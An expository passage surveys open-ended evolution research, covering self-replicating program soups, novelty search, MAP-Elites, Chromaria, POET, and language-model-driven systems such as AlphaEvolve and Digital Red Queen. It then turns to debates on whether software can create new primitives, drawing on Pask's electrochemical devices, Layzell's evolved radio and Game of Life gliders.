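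To find out whether evolving the copying mechanism helped programs solve tasks, Cicala and colleagues built a version in which the system did the copying. This version solved quadratic polynomials in over 96 per cent of runs on average, compared with 50 to 60 per cent when programs had to copy themselves. For cubic polynomials, the success rate was 21 to 31 per cent with built-in copying and 4 to 7 per cent with self-copying. Built-in copying makes no errors and leaves all 32 bytes free for arithmetic. When programs copied themselves, solutions to a given task had more varied ancestors, but this did not make up for the lost space and accuracy.

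Evolution can therefore begin without a fitness function or a handwritten replicator, although the designer still has to choose a language in which short replicators are possible. In the soups without tasks, the improvements researchers describe are mostly better ways of copying and competing for space. Programs evolved to calculate polynomials only where someone had written a test for that.

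## Does search go further when its objective is removed?

In Avida, EQU never evolved when it was the only task that earned a reward. Designers often try to prevent such failures by rewarding partial progress, but rewarding a measure of progress can lead a population away from the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley therefore proposed leaving the goal out of selection and rewarding individuals only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

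### Deception

Suppose a robot starts south of a wall, its goal lies just north of the wall, and it scores higher the closer it ends to the goal. A robot that drives straight to the wall scores well. The only route around the wall starts by going south, away from the goal, so a robot that takes it and runs out of time scores badly. Selection therefore keeps the robots at the wall and discards the one on the right route.

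Researchers call a score like this deceptive because it rises along a path to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. You have to push them further in before you can free them.

Many algorithms keep the population diverse to help it escape dead ends, for instance by making similar individuals share their scores. These methods can help, but they still rely on the original score, so if that score leads away from the goal, a diverse population will be misled too.

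### How novelty search works

Novelty search replaces the score with a measure of how unusual each individual's behaviour is:

1. Each individual in the population acts, and the algorithm records its behaviour as a list of numbers, the behaviour descriptor. For a robot in a maze, this could be the position where it stops.
2. The algorithm compares this descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier individuals. It calculates the mean distance to the *k* most similar ones.
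3. An individual whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive.
4. The most novel individuals become parents, and the process repeats with their mutated offspring.

The novelty of an individual *x* is

ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)] / *k*

where μ₁ to μₖ are its *k* nearest neighbours. Suppose *k* is 3, the goal is at (0, 16), and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 9). Robot A now stops at (0, 10) and robot B at (12, 0).

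| | Distance to the goal | Distances to earlier robots | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 6 | 1, 5, 10 | 5.3 |
| Robot B | 20 | 12, 13, 15 | 13.3 |

A score for closeness favours A, while novelty search favours B. Once B is in the archive, another robot that stops at (12, 0) has neighbours at distances 0, 12 and 13, so its novelty is only 8.3. The reward for any behaviour falls as more individuals adopt it.

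The goal keeps one role. The algorithm still checks whether any individual has reached it, but only to decide when to stop.

### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two walled mazes with dead ends near the goal. Each robot had a neural network, six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles, and four that acted as a compass towards the goal. The networks were evolved with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of the search that differed only in what they selected for, and ran each version 40 times per maze.

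| Selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: mean trials needed | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| For closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| For novelty of final position | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | – | 4 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. NEAT protects diversity by making similar networks share their scores, which is the usual way to keep a search from getting stuck, but it was not enough here.

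The second experiment used a pair of robot legs that could sense only whether each foot touched the ground. One version selected for distance travelled in 15 simulated seconds, and the other for novelty of the path, recorded once a second. Over 50 runs of each version, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those selected for distance travelled 2.88. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best robot selected for distance.

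Robots early in the search fall over, so selecting for distance rewards falling forwards. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically and then topples gets little credit, although walking needs rhythm. Over 40 per cent of the runs that selected for distance ended with gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the novelty score used the timing of the movement and the distance score did not. Lehman and Stanley reply that adding timing to the distance score would have favoured a particular style of walking.

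### The argument against ambitious goals

Lehman and Stanley generalise from these results in a second 2011 paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. Rewarding closeness to a goal assumes that the steps towards the goal resemble it, but often they do not. The ancestors of humans, for example, included flatworms. The more ambitious the goal, the less its early steps are likely to resemble it, and the less a measure of closeness helps. Lehman and Stanley conclude that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves".

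Lehman and Stanley also point out that natural evolution, mathematics, art and technology have no single final goal. They doubt that optimising reproduction, which some people would call the goal of evolution, explains complexity, because large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells. A Darwinian can answer that realised fitness is relative to competitors, so an elephant has to outbreed only other elephants and whatever else could live as elephants do, not bacteria.

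Their most direct evidence of this kind comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like, then publish them for others to develop further. Visitors found images resembling cars, faces and butterflies. The close ancestors of these pictures usually looked like something else, and visitors who set out to evolve a particular kind of image often failed. When researchers used finished pictures as targets and selected for resemblance, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again.

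This last test puts objective-based search at a greater disadvantage than it may seem, because the targets were chosen after Picbreeder's visitors had found them. Nobody had specified beforehand the picture of a car that the visitors found, and a second group of visitors would probably not find the same one. The visitors also chose every parent by eye, so Picbreeder shows what can happen without a shared goal, but not what can happen without human judgement.

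Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one in which following the score leads a reasonable algorithm into dead ends. Objectives therefore fail on deceptive problems by definition, but the claim that harder problems tend to be more deceptive needs evidence. They tested it on 360 randomly generated mazes whose shortest solutions ranged from 10 to 100 steps. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than selecting for closeness to the goal or selecting at random, and it coped better with long routes. But all three methods did worse as the routes grew longer, and none reliably solved more than a few mazes with routes longer than 80 steps.

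In these mazes, search went further without an objective but still could not reach distant goals. Lehman and Stanley take this as tentative evidence that, beyond some level of difficulty, trying to reach a particular goal from a random start may be futile by any method. Novelty search is therefore better for finding out what is possible than for achieving a specific, difficult goal.

### What novelty search still needs from the designer

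The novelty score is itself a fitness function, and selection by it is extrinsic, as it was for Hintze's path-tracing agents. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective normally describes a region of the search space that evolution should move towards, whereas novelty favours no particular region and changes constantly. This fairly answers the charge that novelty is just another goal, but the descriptor still determines which differences count as novel. In the maze, both the goal and the descriptor were positions. If the descriptor had instead counted a robot's left turns, most of the novelty would have had little to do with reaching the goal.

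Lehman and Stanley tested how much the descriptor matters in the hard maze. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route, instead of only its final position, made no significant difference. They also divided the maze into a grid and treated robots that stopped in the same square as identical. This had little effect unless the grid was very coarse. With 16 squares, novelty search needed about 117,000 trials, roughly three times as many as usual.

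Using closeness to the goal as the descriptor hurt performance much more, and novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end counted as identical to one on the correct route at the same distance from the goal, so after the search found the first, the second no longer counted as novel. A descriptor can therefore be crude as long as it distinguishes dead ends from the route around them.

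Novelty search also does poorly when there are too many easy ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could wander off into empty space and be novel by stopping anywhere. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 solved by rewarding closeness to the goal. A long descriptor is not necessarily a problem, since the test with 200 positions succeeded, but in that test the walls still limited where robots could go. One remedy is to ignore novelty in individuals that fail some basic requirement.

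Even inside the walls, novelty search could keep producing robots that stop at slightly different points. This would count as open-ended under Lehman and Stanley's definition, the continual production of novelty, but they admit that a human observer would find it underwhelming. Channon's example of endlessly lengthening bit strings has the same weakness.

Another objection is that a designer can often avoid deception by rewarding well-chosen intermediate goals. Lehman and Stanley accept that this has worked but argue that the designer must already know the steps, which is hardest for ambitious problems. The polynomial experiments of Cicala and colleagues support this argument, since a person would probably not have guessed the sequence of tasks that worked well. In Avida, however, the researchers rewarded a broad set of simpler functions without knowing which ones EQU would use, so rewarding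 many intermediate goals at once may be enough when the right one is unknown.

### Many goals at once: MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms follow this approach by looking for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. One of the best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduce in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* with the example of designing robots. The user chooses what to score, such as speed, and a few features by which designs should differ, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid with one cell for each combination of height range and weight range.

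The algorithm generates random designs, measures them and keeps the fastest in each cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random and mutates the design in it. The mutant goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower design.

Suppose the best tall, light robot moves at 1 metre per second and the best short, heavy one at 5. An ordinary genetic algorithm that selects for speed would soon lose the tall robot. MAP-Elites keeps it until a faster robot of the same build appears, and is equally likely to choose either robot as a parent. If one of the tall robot's mutants is short and heavy and moves at 6 metres per second, it replaces the short, heavy robot that moves at 5.

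Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches aimed at each cell. This supports Lehman and Stanley's point that useful steps need not resemble the goal, although here every step also had to score well on the designer's measure. Mouret and Clune call their own results preliminary.

MAP-Elites brings the objective back but applies it only among similar individuals. The user also fixes the kinds of variety in advance. A grid of 10 heights and 10 weights holds at most 100 designs, and once each cell contains the best design possible, nothing more can change. Some cells may never fill, because no robot of that height and weight can exist or because the search fails to find one.

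### Passing instead of competing: Chromaria

A minimal criterion removes ranking altogether, since an individual either qualifies to reproduce or does not. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, argue that ranking individuals risks discarding those whose descendants would have led somewhere new. They propose four conditions that any open-ended system must meet:

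- Individuals must satisfy a minimal criterion before they reproduce, and the criterion must not be trivial.
- New individuals create new ways of satisfying the criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
- Individuals decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- The way the system represents individuals puts no limit on their size or complexity.

The first condition requires evolution to start from an individual that already satisfies the criterion. On Earth, the criterion is building a working copy of oneself, and evolution started from the first cell.

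Soros and Stanley built an artificial world, Chromaria, to test the conditions. Its creatures' colour patterns and neural networks evolve. Each creature starts at the centre of a mostly white area with coloured borders and has to find a place that matches its own colours, where it can "plant" itself. The program sorts the pixels of the creature's body and the pixels its sensors detect into eight colours, then adds up the differences between each colour's share of the two sets. The creature can plant only if the total is below 1. A creature that is half magenta and half black can plant where its sensors detect 70 per cent magenta and 30 per cent black, because the total is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. On plain white ground the total would be 2.

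Planted creatures stay in the world permanently, so their colours provide new places for others to plant. The 100 most recent planters take turns to reproduce, regardless of their other qualities. Realised fitness still varies, because parents whose offspring usually find a suitable place leave more descendants. Soros and Stanley used novelty search to obtain the first creature.

They tested only one of the four conditions, the one about new opportunities. In half of the runs, the restricted ones, creatures could not sense one another, so the original background remained the only place to plant. Each of the two worlds had five runs of each kind, and each run lasted 50,000 reproductions. The creatures spread out and formed new colour groups in the ordinary runs, but did not expand beyond the original sites in the restricted runs. In the first world, the variance in the creatures' positions,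 sampled along their routes, was about 1,270 in the ordinary runs and 380 in the restricted runs. In the second world, it was about 1,580 in the ordinary runs and 625 in the restricted runs.

The result is clear but not surprising, since the restricted creatures had nowhere new to plant. The variance measures only how widely creatures moved, so it doesn't show whether novelty would continue or complexity would grow. Every creature still faced the same colour-matching task, and Soros and Stanley claim only initial hints of open-ended evolution. The criterion also needs tuning. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) warn that its strictness is easy to overlook when the criterion is implicit in the world. A later dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, describes further Chromaria experiments designed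 to validate the conditions.

The conditions are hard to refute. If a system met all four and still stalled, that would show only that they are not sufficient. Showing that one is unnecessary would require a system that is open-ended without meeting it. Geb might be such a system. It passed Bedau and colleagues' test even though Channon had capped the size of its networks, which seems to violate the condition about complexity. But Soros and Stanley can reply that they do not accept that test as a measure of open-endedness.

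### New tasks and language models

POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, generates new tasks, in the form of obstacle courses, together with two-legged robots that can solve them. It creates courses by mutating existing ones and applies a minimal criterion to them, accepting a course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. Each robot improves on its own course, but POET also tests it on others, where it may do better than the robot already there. As in MAP-Elites, progress on one problem can help with another. POET doesn't need a designer to put the courses in order, although its designers did decide what kinds of obstacle can exist.

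More recent systems use language models to produce the variation. Random changes to a program usually break it, whereas a language model that has learned from existing code is more likely to suggest changes that work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves programs this way. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits it with discoveries in scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the idea to coding agents that rewrite their own code. It keeps weaker agents as well as the best ones, because a weak agent may have strong descendants.

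Digital Red Queen evolves programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Each round evolves a program to beat all previous winners, which makes the method a form of self-play. Within a round, it uses MAP-Elites with two features, the number of processes a program starts and the amount of memory it covers.

| System | What it scores | What it keeps | What the language model does |
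|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Robots on their courses; new courses for difficulty and novelty | Pairs of courses and robots | No language model |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, using an automated test supplied by the user | A database of earlier programs | Proposes changes; can also grade qualities such as simplicity |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents, on programming benchmarks | Agents that still work, including weaker ones | Diagnoses an agent's failures and rewrites its code |
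| Digital Red Queen | Programs, by how they do in battle | The best program in each cell, and each round's winner | Writes and changes programs; does not judge them |

Digital Red Queen shows that a changing objective does not guarantee diversity. After a single round against one opponent, the evolved programs together beat or drew with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each one alone beat only about 28 per cent. With more rounds, individual programs did better against a wide range of opponents, but separate runs produced programs that behaved more and more alike. The objective also changes less over time, because the latest winner is one of two opponents in the second round but only one of 20 in the twentieth.

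All four of these systems use an evaluator. Digital Red Queen depends least on a designer's idea of a good program, because its designers specified only the rules of the game and the aim of surviving. But it still scores every program and uses the scores to select which to keep. Tierra and the random soups of *Computational Life* don't use such scores, but what evolved in them was much narrower.

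Some researchers hope that a model could take over the evaluation. In a limited test of this, Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from a program's code alone how well it would do against human-written opponents. Their predictor, a linear model applied to a language model's numerical summary of the code, accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in performance, so it could not yet replace the battles.

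When no game or test can determine what is interesting, the language model has to judge. Sheth and colleagues report that recent open-ended systems use what the models have implicitly learned about human preferences to steer towards novelty that people find meaningful. This lets novelty search ignore robots that merely stop at another point in a maze, which it could not do before. Evolution still follows a standard from outside the population, but the model learned that standard from data instead of a designer writing it down.

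## Can a computer program create new kinds of things, or only new combinations?

Novelty search can reward only the differences that its behaviour descriptor records, and the designer chooses the descriptor. Designers also chose the set of instructions that make up every program in Tierra, Avida and the BFF soups. Evolution arranged these instructions in ways that surprised the designers, but it never added a new instruction to the set. Peter Cariani thinks no computer program can add to its own basic elements, at least while it runs in isolation.

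Cariani (1997), in *L'émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, calls these basic elements primitives and distinguishes two ways novelty can arise. In combinatoric emergence, existing primitives form a new combination, as letters form a new word. In creative emergence, the system gains a new primitive, as when an alphabet gains a letter.

*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) illustrates primitives with the Khepera, a small research robot. The standard model has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings, so there are 1,024¹⁶, or about 10⁴⁸, possible combinations of readings. A learning program could map these onto wheel speeds in more ways than anyone could try, and all such learning would be combinatoric. If the robot built itself a sensor for magnetism, that would be creative emergence.

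Cariani distinguishes new kinds of things from new combinations by whether an observer needs new variables to predict the system. Suppose the observer predicts a robot's movements from the brightness of the light around it, and the robot learns to approach light instead of avoiding it. The observer has to revise the model but can still use the same variables. If the robot starts turning whenever a magnet is near, the observer must add magnetism to the model. Cariani would say that the model has gained a dimension, which is his sign of creative emergence.

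### Devices that grew their own sensors

In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask experimented with platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. When current flowed between the electrodes, iron threads grew along its path. The threads conducted electricity better than the liquid, so they carried more current, while threads that carried none dissolved. Pask rewarded the device by increasing its limited supply of current, which let it grow more, but he did not specify what it should grow.

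Vibration, temperature, chemicals and magnetic fields also affect such threads. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that Pask trained one device in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew others that detected magnetism or differences in acidity. The first device passes Cariani's test because an observer who had been predicting its behavior from its electric currents alone would have had to add sound to the model.

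The historical evidence is thin, however. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) bases its account of the first "ear" on the memories of Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer, who was there when it grew one night in 1956 or 1957. Beer could not remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded it, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. Beer also recalled hanging a microphone out of the window to pick up traffic noise, but Bird and Di Paolo do not explain how its signal reached the dish. If it arrived as an electric current, Pask and Beer had supplied the sense of hearing, and the threads had only learned to filter the microphone's signal.

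A later example is better documented. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady frequency, from ten transistors and without the capacitors that normally control the timing. A genetic algorithm set about 1,500 switches that determined the wiring, and Layzell scored each circuit by running it on real hardware. The score rose as the output got stronger. If the frequency was above 60 Hz, the score also rose as the frequency became steadier and closer to 25 kHz. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was only noise, because a working oscillator was extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

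Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough to earn a good score over the two-millisecond sampling period. The circuits used tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial. The researchers had not designed this aerial, but the editors of the journal that published Bird and colleagues' account mistakenly credited them with it, and the journal had to print a correction.

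The radio evolved by exploiting a fitness function, so a designer's score does not rule out creative emergence. The physical medium mattered more, because the copper tracks that carried current between the board's components could also pick up radio waves. Layzell had not planned to use this ability. Bird and Layzell propose three conditions for constructing new sensors. The device must exist in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed functions, and those parts must respond to many kinds of disturbance.

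Engineers usually try to suppress such side effects because they make circuits unreliable. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing a circuit's transistors with nominally identical ones could change its frequency by 30 per cent.

### The argument against software

Ordinary computers shield programs from these physical effects, and that shielding is the basis of the argument that software alone cannot create new primitives:

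1. A program's rules and starting state determine which states it can reach.
2. Evolution inside the program recombines the elements of those states, so every result is one of the states the rules already allowed.
3. A new primitive would be an element that none of those states contains.
4. A program without outside input therefore cannot create a new primitive.

Groß and McMullin (2002), in *The Creation of Novelty in Artificial Chemistries*, support the first premise for simulated agents. They define the system's micro-state as the values of all the agents' variables at one moment. Each micro-state determines the next or, if the program uses random numbers, the probability of each possible next micro-state.

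This remains true even if the number of variables grows. Suppose an agent with three variables only copies itself at every step. After ten steps, there are 1,024 agents and 3,072 variables, but nothing interesting has happened. The new variables should not count as new dimensions in Cariani's sense, which makes his test difficult to apply because the observer must already have decided which variables are of the same kind.

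Random numbers do not obviously help a program go beyond its specification. Groß and McMullin point out that parasites and hyper-parasites essentially always appear in Tierra, whichever random numbers a run uses. The random numbers affect when and how these organisms appear, but Tierra's rules are what make parasitism possible.

One objection to the second premise is that even a finite alphabet allows an unlimited number of structures. Two letters form 1,024 strings of length 10 and about a million of length 20, and there is no longest string. A program with unlimited memory therefore need not run out of combinations. But an endless text written with two letters still contains no third letter, so the objection does not refute the argument about primitives.

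The third premise is easier to dispute, because it concerns novelty only at the lowest level of description, where the rules already determine what exists. The conclusion follows, but it does little to settle whether a program can produce new kinds of organism or behaviour. To show that a program cannot, Cariani would also have to show that new combinations cannot be new kinds.

In a later paper, Cariani (1998) argues that computation cannot make up for information missing from the features a designer provides. Suppose a program has to separate edible berries from poisonous ones using only their size and colour, and the two types are identical in both. No calculation will separate them, so the program needs a sensor for another property, such as smell.

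This limits what an isolated program can discover about the outside world, but it is less of a limit on evolution within a simulated world, where everything that affects an organism is already inside the program. Tierra's parasites evolved to use their neighbours' code without any information from outside the computer.

### Possibilities that nobody can list

Bird and Layzell give another reason to doubt that new senses can evolve in a simulation. The experimenter has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor, and must leave out most of the world to keep the program fast enough. Sensors can therefore evolve to detect only the stimuli that the experimenter included.

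According to Bird and Layzell, nature has no such list. They adapt an argument by Lewontin, who observed that there are infinitely many ways to divide the world into niches, and that only the presence of an organism shows which of these divisions are niches. Similarly, a physical disturbance becomes a stimulus only when some organism can use it. For example, one bone in the mammalian ear descends from a bone that was once part of the gills of fish and later supported their jaws. Someone describing the early gill would have had no reason to list hearing as a possible use.

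The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the broader claim that nobody can list the possibilities of the biosphere in advance. In 2022, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman applied this claim to artificial intelligence. They argued that organisms can find and exploit new uses for the things around them, while an algorithm is confined to possibilities that someone has already defined for it.

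However, a system can have unlisted uses even if all its states can be listed. Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 five-bit instructions, so it has about 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, which a short program could in principle print. That list would not show that one organism's copying routine could serve another, because this use depends on which other programs are nearby. Yet parasites that used other organisms' copying routines evolved in Tierra. The difficulty of listing uses therefore doesn't prove that fixed rules cannot generate them.

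Still, Tierra's organisms can affect one another only through code, memory and processor time, whereas a piece of copper has mechanical, chemical, thermal, electrical and magnetic properties. Bird and Layzell's argument is better at explaining why simulated worlds offer so few opportunities than at proving that computation cannot create anything new. They themselves call simulating new sensors "practically impossible", and Bird and colleagues say it is undecided whether pure computation can generate new primitives.

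### New kinds at a higher level

Defenders of software can again object that nature's basic elements and laws may also be fixed. Groß and McMullin add that scientists often assume these elements and laws are simple too. If combinations of fixed elements never count as new kinds, then eyes and wings may not count either.

Cariani could answer that nobody has a complete model of nature, so biologists must keep adding terms to theirs, while a programmer starts with a complete description of the program. But then the difference between nature and a program depends on what the observer knows. The same program could pass Cariani's test for an observer who had not seen its code, then fail once that observer read it.

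Groß and McMullin also distinguish between closed and open agents. Closed agents can perform only the behaviours in their code, such as moving, feeding or reproducing, and evolution can adjust only their settings. Open agents, such as those in Tierra, contain programs that can evolve. The machine that runs these programs stays the same, but the programs can behave in ways that the machine's designer could not have anticipated. Knowing the basic instructions does not help predict how varied the organisms may become.

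A different problem with allowing novelty at higher levels is that it is so easy to find. Huneman (2008) argues in *Emergence Made Ontological?* that the properties of a whole are almost always new relative to those of its parts, giving colour, mass and volume as examples. If every such property counts as emergent, calling a property emergent no longer distinguishes it from most others.

Huneman prefers weak emergence, which he takes from Mark Bedau. A state of a computation is weakly emergent if there is no quicker way to find it than to run the computation. Suppose a row of cells starts as 1, 0, 1, 0, and every cell switches between 0 and 1 at each step. The row has a blinking pattern that no single cell has. But the pattern is not weakly emergent, because one can find the state after a million steps by checking whether a million is even.

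Other computations seem to have no such shortcut. Huneman cites a result about a group of identical automata. At each step, a global rule counts how many automata are in each state and uses the counts to choose one input, 0 or 1, for all of them. There is an efficient way to predict the group's future if the rule treats all states alike, but if it refers to particular states, prediction can belong to a class of problems for which computer scientists have no efficient general method and do not expect to find one. Huneman concludes that weak emergence is objective, because the difference between the two types of rule does not depend on anyone's mental abilities. This conclusion needs some caution, since nobody has proved that efficient methods do not exist, and a hard class of problems can include easy cases.

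Weak emergence supports the view that a deterministic program can produce results its programmer could not have worked out in advance, but it does not establish that those results include new kinds of things. A computation might have to run in full to produce a long string of random-looking digits, which would be weakly emergent but not interesting. Huneman acknowledges this and suggests looking for further structure. In some cellular automata (grids of cells that update according to a fixed rule), researchers can filter out the regular background, leaving "particles" that move and collide in characteristic ways. Researchers can then classify processes by their particles, which gives higher-level kinds some basis beyond an observer's surprise.

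Taylor's reply instead concerns the materials from which organisms are made. He argues that new kinds of behaviour can keep appearing even when the set of possible genomes is fixed. This can happen through a "transdomain bridge", which gives a system access to a new domain of behaviour, or through building blocks whose combined effects are not just the sum of their separate effects.

Layzell's radio is an example of a bridge. The genetic algorithm could only turn a fixed set of switches on or off, so the number of possible genomes never grew. But copper tracks receive radio waves as well as conduct current, so a change to the wiring could let a circuit pick up radio signals. The designer of a simulation could build in a similar bridge by making a creature's shell affect sound as well as provide protection. A shell that evolved for protection might then become useful for communication.

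Cariani could object that nothing fundamentally new would have appeared, because the designer would have supplied both domains. That is true at the lowest level, but the designer would not have specified which creatures would use their shells for sound, or how. Taylor's proposal is therefore a plausible way to make software more inventive. It doesn't remove the limit completely, because a simulation with a fixed set of domains might eventually run out of new connections between them.

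### A glider in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which each cell is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A glider is a group of five living cells that changes shape and returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

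If a glider's living cells start at (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2), they will be at (2, 1), (3, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3) after four steps. After eight steps, the glider shares no living cell with the original, yet it is natural to call it the same glider. The rules refer only to cells and their neighbours, not to moving objects.

An observer who knows the rules and the state of every cell can predict the glider perfectly without the concept of a glider, so by Cariani's test nothing creative has happened for this observer. Another observer might record only how many cells are alive in the left and right halves of the grid. This observer would sometimes see five living cells move from one half to the other and sometimes see them stay, and could predict which only by adding the glider's position and direction to the model.

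The concept of a glider is also useful to the first observer. If a grid of 10,000 cells contains only a glider, they could record its position, direction and current shape instead of 10,000 values. They could also calculate where it will be after a million steps without simulating them, so a lone glider is not weakly emergent, though a complicated collision between many gliders might be.

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère propose a test that fits the glider better. A system passes if its designer describes the local interactions in one language, an observer describes the overall behaviour in another, and the link between the two surprises the observer, even though the observer knows the design. One of their examples is a simulated ant that follows simple rules for turning and repainting squares, yet eventually builds a repeating "highway".

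This makes emergence depend on what an observer finds obvious. Ronald and colleagues think that flocking in simulated birds passed their test in 1987 but may no longer pass because the technique has become familiar. They also quote Cariani's view that the interesting emergence in artificial life is in how simulations change people's thinking. Everyone in this debate can agree on what the glider's cells will do, but not on whether a useful new description is enough to make the glider a new kind of thing.

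### An artificial chemistry

An artificial chemistry is a simulation in which simple molecules react to form others. Groß and McMullin explain that a major reason to build one is to see whether groups of molecules can display novelty even though the rules for the molecules stay the same.

Suppose a dish holds plenty of free molecules A and B, which hardly ever join without help. An AA pair helps A and B join to form AB, and an AB pair helps two As join to form AA. In each step, every 100 pairs of one type help make 30 of the other, and 10 of every 100 pairs fall apart. Neither type of pair copies itself, but because each helps make the other, a dish that starts with 100 of each has 120 of each after one step and 144 after two.

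Suppose an observer counts only free As and Bs. Two dishes have the same number of each, but one also contains 100 pairs of each type. In the next step, that dish loses 60 free As and 20 free Bs, while the other loses almost none. The observer cannot explain the difference without adding pairs to the model. By Cariani's test, the pairs are creatively emergent for this observer but not for the programmer, who already tracks every type of molecule.

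Groß and McMullin make the similar but more general point that deciding whether a system has produced something new at a higher level requires a rule for turning its detailed state into a simpler description. Researchers using different rules can reach different but correct conclusions about the same run. One who counts molecules may see only changes in quantity, while one who looks for self-sustaining groups sees a new group appear.

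Groß and McMullin add an informal requirement that novelty should continue for much longer than a typical simulation. Whether it does is a factual question that neither researcher can settle by choosing a description. Once they agree to look for self-sustaining groups, they can run the chemistry and see whether new types of group keep appearing. A chemistry that produced one group and then nothing else would count against the hope that simple rules are enough, although different rules might do better.

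### A program connected to the world

The argument that software can only produce new combinations applies only to programs without outside input. Once a program has sensors, its rules and starting state no longer determine what it will encounter. But if a person attaches a camera, the new sensor is the designer's addition and does not by itself make the program creative.

Cariani describes several ways a device could extend its own senses. It could build an instrument that converts something it cannot sense into something it can, as a Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks. It could also act on the world and observe the result. Suppose a robot with a camera and an arm faces two boxes that look identical. It pushes both equally hard, and one slides 30 centimetres while the other barely moves. The robot can now tell them apart by how they respond to a push, although its camera has not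 changed.

Whether the robot has gained a new primitive depends on what one counts as a primitive. Its camera still produces the same kinds of readings as before, but Cariani counts each way of acting and observing as a different measurement, because it can provide information that passive observation with the same sensor would miss. An observer would now have to account for the boxes' weight to predict the robot's behavior.

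Most robots have much less freedom to change their sensors. *Metasensor* (2024) observes that evolving a robot's sensors often means choosing a combination from a library the designer supplied. *Glamour muscles* (2023) similarly objects that even when machines can add and remove their own components, engineering decisions still determine what they can use or model.

A program with an internet connection is harder to classify. All the data it receives are bytes with 256 possible values, so at this level it receives only new combinations. But those bytes might come from an earthquake sensor that someone installed yesterday. If the program finds the data and begins to act on them, an observer will have to account for ground movements to predict what it does. The program has gained access to something new, but it did not build the sensor. If it had persuaded someone to build the sensor, people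 might reasonably disagree about whether the program, the person or both had created the new sense.

Some of this disagreement is about how to assign credit, and more data about the program would not resolve it. Cariani himself accepts that both descriptions can fit the same case, and gives the pitch of a complex tone as an example. A sound made of frequencies of 400, 600 and 800 Hz repeats 200 times a second, and people typically hear a pitch corresponding to 200 Hz, although the sound does not contain that frequency. One can describe this pitch as a combination of the patterns already present or as a new pattern. *Computational Models of Emergent Properties* (2008) likewise argues that computational models cannot answer general metaphysical questions about emergence but may explain particular cases.

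Experiments could answer other questions in the dispute. Researchers could repeat Pask's work with a complete record of how sound reached the threads. They could also evolve the same circuits on real hardware and in increasingly detailed simulations, then compare how often the circuits in each use a signal that nobody intended them to use. This may be difficult, because when Layzell simulated his evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the physical circuits, they did not oscillate.

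## What emerges when many learning agents interact?

Cariani's argument concerns what an isolated program can add to its own basic elements. When several agents learn together, each one's world includes the others, so it changes as they learn. The agents might therefore keep setting one another new problems that no designer wrote. In some experiments on this idea, every agent has an explicit reward, such as winning a game, while in others the agents have no common goal and researchers watch what they do.

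These experiments also differ in where agents store what they learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its neural network so that rewarded actions become more likely. The language-model agents in newer experiments usually keep their network unchanged, so they have to store anything they learn outside it, in programs, notes or messages.

### A fixed reward with a moving target

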